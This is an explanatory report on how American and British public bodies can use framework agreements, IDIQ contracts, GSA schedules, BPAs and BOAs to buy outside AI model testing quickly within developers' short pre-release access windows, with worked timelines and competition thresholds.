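# Framework Agreements and Indefinite-Delivery Contracts for On-Call AI Model Testing

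## On-call testing and the time a developer allows

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both institutes seek pre-release access, which lets them test a new model before the public can use it. Developers grant this access voluntarily and largely decide when it starts.

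An institute's own staff can run many of the tests, but some need outside specialists. Testing whether a model helps a novice through a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory and people to recruit and supervise volunteers, and testing whether it can attack a power station's control system requires someone who knows such systems well. People with these skills mostly work for companies, universities and non-profit groups, so the institute has to buy their time. On-call testing is an arrangement for buying it at short notice. If the developer opens access on a Monday, for example, the institute wants the outside team at work that week or the next.

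The relevant period is the access window, which runs from the start of pre-release access to the last date when findings can still affect the release. It closes before release day because the developer needs time to act on the findings. If the window lasts two weeks and hiring the testers takes two months, the model will already be in public use when testing starts.

### What a standing vehicle moves forward

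Above certain contract values, procurement law in the United States, Britain and the European Union generally requires a public body to advertise what it wants and let suppliers compete, rather than agree a fee directly with a specialist it trusts. Competition puts pressure on prices and makes it harder for an official to steer public money to a friend. It also gives a chance to firms the buyer has never heard of, which has some value in a field as young as AI testing.

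A competitive procurement for specialised services takes at least weeks, and more often months. Officials write a description of the work, publish it, wait for suppliers to prepare bids, score the bids against announced criteria, and check that the winner is sound. Losing bidders can usually challenge the result. The law makes exceptions for real emergencies, but a buyer who could have foreseen the need has a weak claim to one. An institute that exists to test new models is in this position, because it should expect new models to arrive.

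But it can do much of the work beforehand. A standing vehicle is a contract or agreement that a public body sets up in advance so that it can later place orders, each for a specific piece of work. British and European buyers often use a framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders with one or more selected suppliers. A common American form is the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which guarantees the supplier a minimum amount of business, sets a maximum, and leaves the timing and content of the work to later orders.

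A standing vehicle lets the buyer do in advance the work that does not depend on the particular model. Months before any developer calls, the buyer can advertise, compare evaluators, check their finances and security, and settle daily rates, liability, confidentiality and the ownership of results. The rest has to wait for the order. The buyer must then write down what this model needs testing for and choose the supplier, either by direct award (naming one without a new competition) or by mini-competition (a short contest among suppliers already admitted to the vehicle). It must also agree a price for the job, confirm that the money is available, check that the evaluator has no conflict of interest involving the developer, and find an official with the authority to sign. These tasks may each be short, but they all fall inside the access window and depend on particular people being free that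 week. A vehicle therefore helps more when it leaves less of this work until the order, and vehicles differ a good deal in how much they leave.

### Three dates

Claims about speed in on-call testing often conflate three dates: when the buyer sets up the contract vehicle, when it signs an order, and when testing begins.

Suppose an institute signs a framework agreement with an evaluator on 1 March. A developer opens access to a new model on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 July. The institute signs an order on 12 June, and the evaluator's staff get working accounts and start testing on 19 June. The institute can truthfully report that it had a contract in place three months before the model arrived and that it placed an order within 11 days of getting access. But the evaluator waited 18 days to start testing and had 12 days left before release, some of which the developer would have needed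 for repairs. Of these figures, only the 12 days bears directly on how much testing took place.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the US Defense Department should bring in outside assessors to review how the government evaluates advanced models. It suggests federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which work for government sponsors under agreements that restrict outside business. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts and the secure facilities and technical staff that the work requires. The existing contracts settle the first date, and the secure facilities probably make the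 third date earlier. The second date remains open, because a contract already in force does not by itself determine how quickly the department could place an order for work on a particular model.

The time available for ordering also depends on when the developer gives notice. If a developer tells an institute about upcoming access a month ahead, officials can draft the order, and perhaps sign it, before the window opens. A slow ordering procedure with good notice may therefore work better than a quick one with none.

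### CAISI's agreements with developers

Permission to test a model comes from an agreement between the institute and the developer, separate from any contract with an outside evaluator. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI will evaluate models before deployment and conduct targeted research. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the new agreements also allow assessments after deployment, and that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda of understanding.

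These agreements give CAISI a route to the models of five leading American developers, but the public descriptions specify no minimum number of days and no notice period. An official planning an on-call contract around them would know that access is likely but have little idea when it will begin or how long it will last. The provision for testing after deployment eases the problem somewhat, since an order that arrives too late to affect the release can still provide an assessment of the released model, which may be worth having but is a different service from testing before release.

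CAISI might also want outside help because of its remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks its evaluations should focus on, and few organisations have deep expertise in all three. The centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers. Such an agreement might make it easier to work with an outside team, though it need not involve payment.

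The name on that page is the third for the centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under President Trump's direction, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). Axios links that change to an expected shift in purpose from AI safety towards AI acceleration, but notes that the centre kept testing models.

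The second renaming, to CAISSI, came in 2026, but NIST's page gives no date or reason for it. The old name was still in use after 16 June, since it appears on the centre's assessment of a Chinese model released that day. The most likely cause is an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, as the new name does. CAISI is the more convenient name to keep because the developer agreements use it.

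### Executive Order 14409 and its 30 days

On 2 June 2026, a month after the CAISI agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is the source of the only official figure for the length of American access. (An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, not an order for testing work.) Short accounts of the executive order tend to give the figure without its conditions.

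The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days, in consultation with NIST and others, to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' skill at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process is to include a threshold above which the director of the NSA may designate a model a "covered frontier model". Through the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development meets that description, give the federal government access to it, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access.

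The access may last up to 30 days, counted back from the date the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". A developer could offer only four days and still be within the terms. It could also offer none, because the executive order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The 30 days end when the model goes to the other trusted partners, which may be some time before public release. An institute cannot tell from the 30-day figure alone how long that gap will be. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the trusted partners another 14, federal testers could have 44 days before public release, provided the developer let them continue through the second stage. If the developer skipped that stage or kept it very short, the 30 days would end at or just before public release.

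The provision is also narrower than CAISI's remit because it applies only to models that cross a threshold of cyber capability. It therefore includes no specific guarantee of access for a team studying biological risks, although such a team might well want to see a covered model. Access goes to the federal government, subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property. It is unclear from the text whether a private evaluator working under a government order may share that access, and getting the developer's consent to outside testers could itself cause delay. The executive order also provides no funding, and agencies must carry it out subject to the availability of appropriations.

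Developers are allowed to ask about a model while it is still under development, so someone in government may learn of it well before the 30 days begin. If the officials who buy testing also heard about it, they could have an order ready. They might not hear, because the NSA makes the determination and CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that a White House official had confirmed that the agencies finished the framework by the deadline, and that talks on next steps were under way. The test measures and reporting requirements remained undisclosed, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). More than two months later, the administration still had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in Lawfare,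 listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The framework may therefore attach conditions to the executive order's 30 days that outsiders cannot see.

### The request that American agencies test first

Conner's question about foreign governments was a practical one for AISI. In September 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. According to Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, the stated reason was that the government wanted to be sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with allies. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

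The reasoning resembles that of the executive order. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the order foresees that the US government would get an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. An allied institute might count as a trusted partner, but nobody outside government can tell because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, there are no established criteria for who qualifies.

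Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that access was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the effect differed between developers.

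The request meant that AISI and the American agencies would test one after the other, when they could have tested at the same time. If a model is ready for outside testers 40 days before its public release and both governments start at once, each has 40 days. If the American agencies go first and take 30, AISI has 10, and it loses another day for each day they overrun. AISI would also not know when its turn would come. This makes on-call work harder to buy, because an evaluator who must be free at some unknown point in the next two months has to turn down other work or keep people idle.

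The request seems not to have lasted. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without White House objection. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Two days later, Conner still considered the matter open. If the Telegraph was right, the length of AISI's testing window again depends on each developer's goodwill, as it did before September. The episode showed that a third party can shorten or close that window within weeks. AISI could not have guarded against this in its contracts with evaluators, except perhaps with terms that let it postpone or cancel an order cheaply.

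### Five, 14 and 30 days

Public accounts often report that institutes tested a model but omit how many days they had. NIST (2025), for example, described how CAISI, working with AISI, found security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and how both companies then made concrete improvements. This is good evidence that government testing can change a product, but NIST didn't give the length of access, and the improvements could have come before or after a release. De Zoete's remark about GPT-6 Astra similarly establishes that AISI had a testing window, but not how long it was. As of late September, AISI had had no access to Mythos 5.1.

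The negotiations over the executive order are indirect evidence of how much time government and industry consider tolerable. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed text with an earlier draft. That draft, from May 2026, would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and the administration rejected it. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the limit to 14 days. The signed order sets it at 30. All three limits are maximums, so they probably overstate what a tester will ordinarily get, but they suggest that a buyer should plan for a few weeks and be ready for less.

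From the length of access one can work back to the last useful day for signing an order. Let *A* be the days of access before release, *R* the days the developer needs to act on findings, *S* the days between signature and the first test, and *T* the days of testing. The access window is then *A* − *R*, and the institute must sign by day

*A* − *R* − *S* − *T*.

If a developer allows 30 days of access and takes three days to respond, and the evaluator needs three days to start and ten to test, the institute must sign the order by day 14. With 14 days of access and a smaller job that needs two, two and five days for the same steps, it must sign by day 5. These inputs are only illustrative, and a study with human volunteers could easily need more than ten days of testing, so it might not finish in time even if the institute signed quickly. Under the first set of assumptions, an order signed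 on day 30 would require 46 days of access. That is longer than the executive order's period, though a developer could reach it by keeping federal testers on through a 16-day trusted-partner stage. Unless the developer does that or gave ample notice, a buyer who needs 30 days to sign is in practice buying tests of a released model.

The institute can test any standing vehicle against these three figures by asking whether it can sign an order within 5 days, within 14, or only within 30. These are calendar days, so five days may contain only three working ones. The count starts when the developer opens access and stops when an official with authority to commit the money signs the order. It excludes the time spent setting up the vehicle beforehand and the wait between signature and the first test.

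## American contract forms that permit later orders

American contracting staff often call a standing vehicle "pre-competed", meaning that suppliers have already competed for a place on it and an agency can order without a new competition, but this is truer of some vehicles than others. An agency holding an IDIQ contract with one supplier can place orders within its limits without further competition. Under a basic ordering agreement (BOA), the contracting officer must obtain competition before each order, much as if the agreement did not exist. The GSA schedule and the blanket purchase agreement (BPA) fall between these two.

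To compare these contract forms, suppose CAISI wants to know whether a new model helps novices through a laboratory procedure, and an outside evaluator offers a three-week study for $300,000. Of this, $180,000 pays for six specialists, each working 15 days at $2,000 a day, and $120,000 pays for the laboratory and the volunteers. These figures are illustrative, but the total matters because several purchasing rules change at the simplified acquisition threshold, below which officers may use simpler procedures. The threshold for most purchases rose from $250,000 to $350,000 in October 2025, so this study is now below it but would previously have been above it.

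### The rules in force after the overhaul

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchasing by federal agencies. A 2025 executive order led to a rewrite of the entire regulation. The FAR Council, which maintains it, posted replacement text part by part, and agencies adopted the text through class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the codified FAR. The Department of Commerce (2025), which includes NIST and CAISI, gave its contracting officers revised language for Parts 1 to 53.

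The formal rulemaking is still under way. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the FAR Council published proposed rules on 18 September 2026 for the parts covering schedules, simplified purchasing and contract types. Comments were due by 19 October, and the council gave no date for final rules. But virtually all agencies already use the replacement text, so the codified FAR may contain provisions that officers no longer follow. For example, *Subpart 16.5* (2026) still contained the older IDIQ provisions in March 2026. The replacement for Part 16, published as *FAR Overhaul*, covers both IDIQ contracts and BOAs.

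The overhaul did not change the legal nature of any of the four forms. For schedules, it mainly moved the ordering procedures from the FAR to the regulations of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA (2025) lists two changes for IDIQ contracts with several suppliers, known as multiple-award contracts. Agencies may now set up BPAs under any multiple-award contract, as they already could under schedules, and the text provides for "on-ramps" and "off-ramps", which let an agency add or remove suppliers during the contract's life.

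### IDIQ contracts

An IDIQ contract binds both sides from the day they sign it. The agency must buy a guaranteed minimum, and the supplier must fill any orders up to the maximum. The minimum is legally required because an agency free to buy nothing would have promised nothing in return for the supplier's commitment, and the contract might be unenforceable. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, the minimum must therefore be more than nominal, but it should not exceed the amount the government is fairly certain to order.

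The supplier's duty to perform is valuable for on-call testing because an evaluator with an IDIQ contract ordinarily cannot refuse an order within the contract's terms in favor of a better-paying client. The contract may cap the size of each order and the amount the agency can order in a given period, so a small evaluator could agree to run one study at a time.

Suppose CAISI's contract has a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $3 million. If CAISI orders nothing, it still owes $50,000. If it orders the $300,000 biological study, it has met the minimum and may order up to another $2.7 million of work. CAISI does not need to have or spend the full $3 million, but each order must identify the funds that will pay for it. Orders must also fall within the contract's scope of work. If the contract covers only cybersecurity tests, CAISI cannot use it for a biological study, even if it has not reached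 the maximum.

The contract can set prices in varying detail. If it fixes only the $2,000 daily rate, the officer still has to agree on the number of specialists, the number of days and the laboratory costs when ordering. A fixed price for a whole study with a stated number of volunteers would leave much less to negotiate. If the contract sets no price for a service, the officer must establish one for the order.

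Fixed prices are the default. An officer who wants to pay by the hour must make a written finding that no other contract type is suitable, and the order needs a ceiling price. Executive Order 14402, of 30 April 2026, added a further approval for large contracts, and GSA records that the administration wrote it into the replacement text on 30 June. At most civilian agencies, including Commerce, the head of the agency (or a senior delegate) must approve a justification for work worth $10 million or more that lacks a fixed price. For a single-supplier IDIQ contract, the officer adds up the value of all forecast orders without fixed prices. A $300,000 hourly order would not need this approval on its own, but a contract expected to produce $12 million of such orders would, unless it counted as research and development, which is exempt. CAISI would at least face that approval while setting up the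 contract, before any access window opened.

Whether an order needs its own competition depends on how many suppliers hold the contract. Contracting officers must generally prefer several suppliers, but they may choose one when, for example, the service is highly specialised, a single award would bring better terms, or the whole contract is worth no more than the simplified acquisition threshold. If only one supplier holds the contract, CAISI could order the study without another competition. The term "pre-competed" is then accurate if the agency held a competition for the original contract.

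When an agency has awarded contracts to several suppliers, the contracting officer must give each a fair opportunity to be considered for any order above the micro-purchase threshold, which is $15,000 for most purchases. Part 6 of the FAR, which contains the general requirement for full and open competition, does not apply to these orders. For a $300,000 order, the officer must fairly consider every contract holder offering the service, but may use information already on file instead of asking for new bids. CAISI could choose by comparing the holders' laboratories, rates and earlier work. Urgency is one of the exceptions to the fair opportunity requirement.

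The contract's maximum length depends on the agency and the service. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard can normally set an ordering period of up to five years and extend it to ten. A contract for "advisory and assistance services" is limited to five years, including extensions, with exceptions for cases such as a delayed replacement contract. On-call testing for CAISI would probably count as such a service, because the FAR definition includes studies and evaluations that support government decisions.

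### GSA schedules

A GSA schedule contract is a type of IDIQ contract between GSA and one supplier, under which other agencies may place orders. GSA sets the general terms and negotiates maximum prices for the listed goods and services, usually hourly rates for specialists. The contract normally runs for five years, with options that can extend it to 20. GSA's standard clause has long guaranteed only $2,500 in orders over the contract's life, so an evaluator that joins a schedule may seek orders but has very little assurance of receiving any.

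GSA accepts schedule offers continuously and makes an award to any firm that meets its requirements and offers acceptable prices, so suppliers compete mostly when an agency places an order. In a 2004 rulemaking notice, the councils then responsible for the FAR explained that ordering agencies did not have to seek competition outside the schedules, but had to follow the schedule ordering procedures for a purchase to meet the requirement for full and open competition. A schedule order is thus "pre-competed" only in the sense that the agency can limit its search to schedule holders.

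The ordering procedures for the Federal Supply Schedules (FSS) used to be in Part 8, but GSA now writes them. In *A Revolutionary Overhaul of the FSS Ordering Procedures* (2025), the Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, calls this move the most consequential change to the revised Part 8. GSA says the new version keeps only the essential requirements for placing orders and setting up BPAs, to make both faster. On 22 September 2026, GSA proposed a rule to make the transfer permanent.

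For the biological study, CAISI's officer would look for schedule holders whose contracts cover this kind of testing. The officer can use the negotiated rates to decide whether $2,000 a day is an acceptable price for a specialist, but still has to judge whether the study needs 90 days of specialist work. Laboratory supplies and volunteer payments may not be on the schedule, and GSA has separate rules for materials added to an order. Before the overhaul, an officer would normally have sent a request for services of this size to at least three schedule holders.

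An evaluator with no schedule contract cannot receive a schedule order, even if CAISI knows it is the best candidate, because the order is a purchase under the supplier's own contract with GSA. Inviting the evaluator to quote alongside schedule holders would not solve this, because the rules that let the agency limit its search apply only to purchases from those holders. To hire the evaluator directly, CAISI would have to use another contract vehicle or hold a separate procurement.

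The evaluator can, however, work as a subcontractor. A schedule holder takes the order, CAISI pays the holder, and the holder pays the evaluator. The work must still fall within the scope of the holder's contract, and CAISI must pay that contract's prices. GSA also permits team arrangements in which several firms share an order as equals, but each firm needs its own schedule contract. A firm that joins such a team without one is legally a subcontractor to one of its members.

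The National Law Review expects the revised Part 8 to put more pressure on firms without a "best-in-class" contract to team or subcontract. These contracts are government-wide vehicles that agencies now have to look to first. For pre-release testing, subcontracting would add the contract holder's fee, and the developer may also have to approve two organisations instead of one.

Joining a schedule usually takes several months, and sometimes close to a year, including the time to prepare the offer and GSA's review. The applicant must provide financial records and evidence of past work, justify its prices, and then negotiate. An evaluator that applies on the day a developer opens access will almost certainly miss even a 30-day window. A small non-profit might reasonably decide not to apply, because it would take on the paperwork with only $2,500 guaranteed.

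### Blanket purchase agreements

A BPA works rather like a charge account. The agency and the supplier agree on terms for repeated purchases, but the BPA itself usually does not commit either of them to a purchase. It guarantees no minimum, and an evaluator that is busy when CAISI calls can normally decline the work. A binding commitment to do particular work arises only with an order.

An agency can place a BPA under a schedule with one or more schedule contract holders. The schedule sets the basic terms and maximum rates, but the agency can negotiate discounts and add its own terms, such as rules on handling an unreleased model. The agency holds a competition among schedule holders when it sets up the BPA. Under the rules before the overhaul, an agency with a single BPA holder could order directly, while one with several holders generally had to let them compete for larger orders. These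 BPAs usually lasted up to five years.

If CAISI had a schedule BPA with one biological evaluator, it could have placed the $300,000 order without another competition. "Pre-competed" describes such an order fairly well, because the agency would already have compared suppliers. But CAISI could not use a schedule BPA with an evaluator outside the schedule, because the BPA is based on the supplier's GSA contract. A BPA would also give CAISI less security than its own IDIQ contract, since the evaluator would have made no separate promise to be available.

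The overhaul extended this type of BPA to all multiple-award contracts, if the contract authorises it. Suppose an agency has such a contract with eight evaluators and expects to buy $3 million of biological testing over several years. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, it would notify all the evaluators offering that service, because the BPA's total value determines how much competition it needs. The agency might then choose two for the BPA. For a later order of $300,000, the officer would need to consider only those two and could use the lighter rules for small orders. The agency would have completed most of the selection before it knew which model needed testing.

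The other type of BPA is a direct agreement between an agency and a supplier under simplified purchasing rules. It does not involve GSA or a schedule contract, so it is open to an evaluator that has never sold to the government through a catalogue. The BPA may include a price list, or the parties may agree on a price at each purchase. The agency chooses how long the agreement lasts.

This type of BPA does little to settle competition in advance. The traditional FAR text expressly said that having a BPA did not justify buying from only one source. Officers using simplified procedures must seek as much competition as is practicable, a lower standard than the full and open competition of Part 6. They can often meet it by asking a few suppliers for quotations. If only one supplier is reasonably available, they can record the reason and buy from it. The overhaul gathered the rules for commercial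 purchases in Part 12. The contents list in Schwabe's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) shows that this part has its own section on restricting competition.

CAISI could use such a BPA for the $300,000 study because the price is below the simplified acquisition threshold. It would probably ask two or three suitable evaluators for short quotations, whether or not they had BPAs. The agreement saves time negotiating confidentiality, payment and ownership of results, but the officer has to justify the choice of supplier again.

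### Basic ordering agreements

On paper, a BOA looks well suited to AI testing. Under the FAR, it is meant for cases where an agency expects to buy a good deal from a supplier but is uncertain about the specific items, quantities and prices. It contains the terms for future orders, a description of the services, and methods for pricing and issuing the orders. It guarantees no minimum, and the government may not even imply that it will place orders.

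A basic ordering agreement (BOA) is expressly not a contract. It must specify when each order becomes one, for example when the supplier accepts the order or when a set number of days passes without a refusal. An evaluator can therefore usually turn down work, although the BOA may require it to do so quickly. The *FAR Overhaul* text sets no maximum duration for a BOA and drops the old requirement to review each one every year.

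The overhaul did not relax the rule on competition. Before issuing an order under a BOA, the officer must still "obtain competition in accordance with part 6", get the same justifications and approvals as for a separate contract, and comply with the rules on public notices where they apply. If CAISI had a BOA with a single evaluator and wanted to give that evaluator a large order without competition, it would therefore need the same legal justification as it would without the BOA.

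An agency can advertise widely for BOA holders and then have only those holders compete for each order. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) does this for AI specialists. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Talent 2.0 Basic Ordering Agreement (BOA) Ordering Guide* (2025) describes five-year agreements with vetted small businesses, with no minimum purchase and no sole-source orders. The guide allows 14 days for the requirements package, 30 for the request for proposals, seven for evaluation and seven for award. If the stages run in sequence, they take 58 days, nearly twice the 30 days of access contemplated in the June executive order. The guide predates the overhaul and concerns staffing, so it is only a rough indication of what a testing order would require.

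The CDAO guide also includes rules that put some pressure on suppliers that have promised very little. Holders must submit a proposal for each order unless the officer excuses them because of a conflict of interest, and they are allowed a limited number of refusals a year. An institute could copy these rules to discourage evaluators from joining its list and then never bidding, but the rules would not require a firm to keep its laboratory free.

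Simplified procedures make a BOA more useful for small orders. Part 6 does not govern purchases made under those procedures, so the instruction to follow Part 6 should not require full and open competition for the $300,000 study. CAISI could seek quotations from a few evaluators, or record why only one was reasonably available. However, this exemption depends on the size of the purchase, so CAISI would have it without a BOA.

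The BOA adds a set of agreed terms and, potentially, an earlier start. Normally the evaluator may not begin until the parties have fixed the price. The officer can allow work to start sooner if the order has a ceiling price and the BOA contains adequate procedures for pricing the order early in the work. For instance, CAISI could issue the order with a ceiling of $300,000 and let the evaluator begin recruiting volunteers while the two agree on how many to use.

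### The forms compared

The table lists the two types of BPA separately because they differ in who can hold one and in how much competition an order still needs.

| Form | Who is bound before an order | Guaranteed purchase | Prices | Competition already held | Competition for a $300,000 order | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDIQ contract | Both sides, within the minimum and maximum | Yes, more than nominal | In the contract or set for each order | Usually for the contract | None with one supplier; fair consideration of all holders with several | Five years for advisory services; otherwise varies by agency |
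| GSA schedule | Supplier and GSA, under the schedule contract | Yes, but very small | Maximum rates agreed with GSA | Open admission, with review by GSA | Comparison of schedule holders | Up to 20 years with options |
| BPA under a schedule | Neither side to any particular purchase | No | Schedule rates, often with discounts | Among schedule holders | Usually none with one holder; some with several | Usually up to five years |
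| BPA under simplified rules | Neither | No | Price list or separate quotations | Little that counts towards later orders | As much as is practicable | Set by the agreement |
| BOA | Neither | No | Agreed method, then a price for each order | None that satisfies the rule for later orders | As much as is practicable under simplified rules; otherwise Part 6 | Set by the agreement |

The order in the example is only $50,000 below the simplified acquisition threshold, so a modest change in the study could raise its price above the threshold. If the evaluator needed more volunteers and raised its price to $360,000, CAISI could still order directly under a single-supplier IDIQ contract. Under a multiple-award contract, the officer would have to notify every holder offering the service. Under a BOA, the order would need full and open competition or a formal justification, unless the study counted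 as a commercial service, for which simplified procedures extend to much larger purchases. Evaluators sell similar studies to AI developers, so the study arguably qualifies, but the officer would have to decide. CAISI could not avoid these requirements by splitting the study into two smaller orders, because the FAR has long forbidden agencies to divide a purchase merely to stay below a threshold.

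## Placing an American order, step by step

Suppose CAISI has IDIQ contracts with four evaluators that offer biological testing, and wants one of them to run the $300,000 study. A developer opens access on a Monday. Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit federal money, can issue the order. If a CAISI scientist phoned an evaluator and asked it to begin, the government would have no duty to pay, and a senior official would have to decide later whether to approve the commitment.

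### From request to signature

The program office, here CAISI's biology team, first writes a statement of work. An order must specify all the tasks, so a request to "test the model for biological risk" would be too vague. The team has to choose the laboratory procedure, the number of volunteers, what the comparison group uses in place of the model, and the date of the report. No rule sets a deadline for this step, and it can easily take a week or two if the scientists are still working out what the model can do. With a template from an earlier study, they might finish in an afternoon.

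The same team estimates the cost before it sees any proposal, which gives the officer a figure to compare with the evaluators' prices. The cost of the specialists' time is easy to estimate because the contract sets a daily rate. Laboratory and volunteer costs are harder to estimate unless the team has recent invoices or the contract fixes those prices too.

A budget official then certifies that suitable funds are available and reserves them. This is quick if CAISI set money aside for testing at the start of the year, but if the money has to come from another project, the managers involved may argue about it for weeks. Federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, even when the access window is short.

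The contracting officer checks that the requested work is within the contract's scope, that the ordering period is still open and that the order will not take the contract over its maximum. The officer then approaches the evaluators. For a new contract above the simplified acquisition threshold, an agency must generally publish a notice 15 days before it requests proposals and then allow at least 30 days for replies, although purchases of commercial services can go faster. Neither period applies to an order under an existing IDIQ contract, so using one can save up to 45 days.

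If the officer asks for proposals, the evaluators need time to check their staff's availability and price the job. The officer sets the deadline and can ask for two pages and a price. Scientists from the program office usually judge the technical side, while the officer judges the price, which must be a factor in the choice. The officer can hear oral presentations and does not have to write an evaluation plan or score the proposals.

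The Section 809 Panel, which Congress created to simplify defence purchasing, found in its *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2019) that contracting staff frequently chose complex selection procedures designed for new contracts over the streamlined ones meant for orders. The complex procedures could take weeks for a choice that the law allows in a day, and the panel considered the extra steps unnecessary.

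To make the award, the officer records the reasons for the choice, obtains any legal review the agency requires, and signs the order. The order must state the price, the schedule, the place of work and the account to be charged. Negotiating any price that the contract leaves open, such as laboratory costs, could delay an order that is otherwise ready.

The law sets no minimum number of days for any of these steps. For orders above $7.5 million, the officer must give evaluators a "reasonable response period", but the rules don't define its length.

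### How fair opportunity grows with the order

The fair opportunity rule prevents an agency from admitting several suppliers to a contract and then giving all the work to a favourite. The officer may not allocate orders among the holders or designate a preferred one if that would deny the others fair consideration. This probably rules out a simple rota in which each order goes to whichever evaluator is on call. But the officer can partly achieve the same purpose by making the ability to start on a given day a selection factor.

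For the $300,000 study, the officer can rely on information already on file. If CAISI kept a file on each of the four evaluators, the officer could compare them when the model arrived, phone the best candidate to check that it was available, and write a short note explaining the choice.

For a $360,000 order, the officer would have to notify all four contract holders. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2011) introduced this requirement for orders above the simplified acquisition threshold. The notice can be a full request for proposals or a brief statement that the agency intends to place an order, with details sent only to holders that reply. The brief version suits pre-release testing better because the developer may not want four outside organisations to learn about its model when only one will test it.

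For orders above $7.5 million, the notice must also state the agency's requirements and the main selection factors with their relative importance, and losing bidders are entitled to an explanation. The threshold was $6 million until October 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's comparison of the old and new texts.

The table shows the current thresholds for a civilian agency ordering under a multiple-award contract. The last column covers protests, which are formal legal challenges to a purchase.

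| Value of the order | Competition among contract holders | To order without that competition | What a losing holder can protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Any holder able to do the work | Nothing further | Scope, period or contract maximum only |
| Above $15,000, up to $350,000 | Fair consideration of all, from existing information if adequate | Officer's written reason | Scope, period or contract maximum only |
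| Above $350,000, up to $900,000 | Notice to all; fair consideration of every response | Full justification, certified by the officer | Scope, period or contract maximum only |
| Above $900,000, up to $7.5 million | Same | Full justification, approved by the competition advocate | Scope, period or contract maximum only |
| Above $7.5 million, up to $10 million | Notice with selection factors; reasonable response period | Same | Scope, period or contract maximum only |
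| Above $10 million, up to $20 million | Same | Same | Any ground, at the Government Accountability Office |
| Above $20 million | Same | Full justification, approved at a more senior level | Any ground, at the Government Accountability Office |

These rules could still change. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a Wiley guide to the process, notes that some proposed rules go further than the replacement text agencies now use.

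### Ordering without fair opportunity

An officer can skip fair opportunity if the need is so urgent that the procedure would cause "unacceptable delays". Other exceptions cover work that only one holder can do to the required standard, a logical follow-on to an earlier order, and an order needed to satisfy a guaranteed minimum. A guaranteed minimum would rarely pay for a whole study. If each evaluator's contract guaranteed $50,000, CAISI could use the last exception for about $50,000 of work.

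The exception for a single capable supplier requires the work to be unique or highly specialised. CAISI might use it if the study needed a secure laboratory and only one of the four evaluators had one. The exception would be harder to defend for an ordinary laboratory study, because CAISI admitted all four to the contract as capable of such work.

A logical follow-on fits repeated testing better. CAISI would first give all four evaluators a fair opportunity to win a study of one model. When the next model arrived, CAISI could order the same study from the same evaluator, on the grounds that repeating it avoids the cost of designing a new one and makes the results easier to compare. The officer must explain why the second order follows from the first, for example in its scope, timing or value. A cyber test would not follow logically from a biological one, and the argument probably weakens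 as an agency bases more orders on a single old competition.

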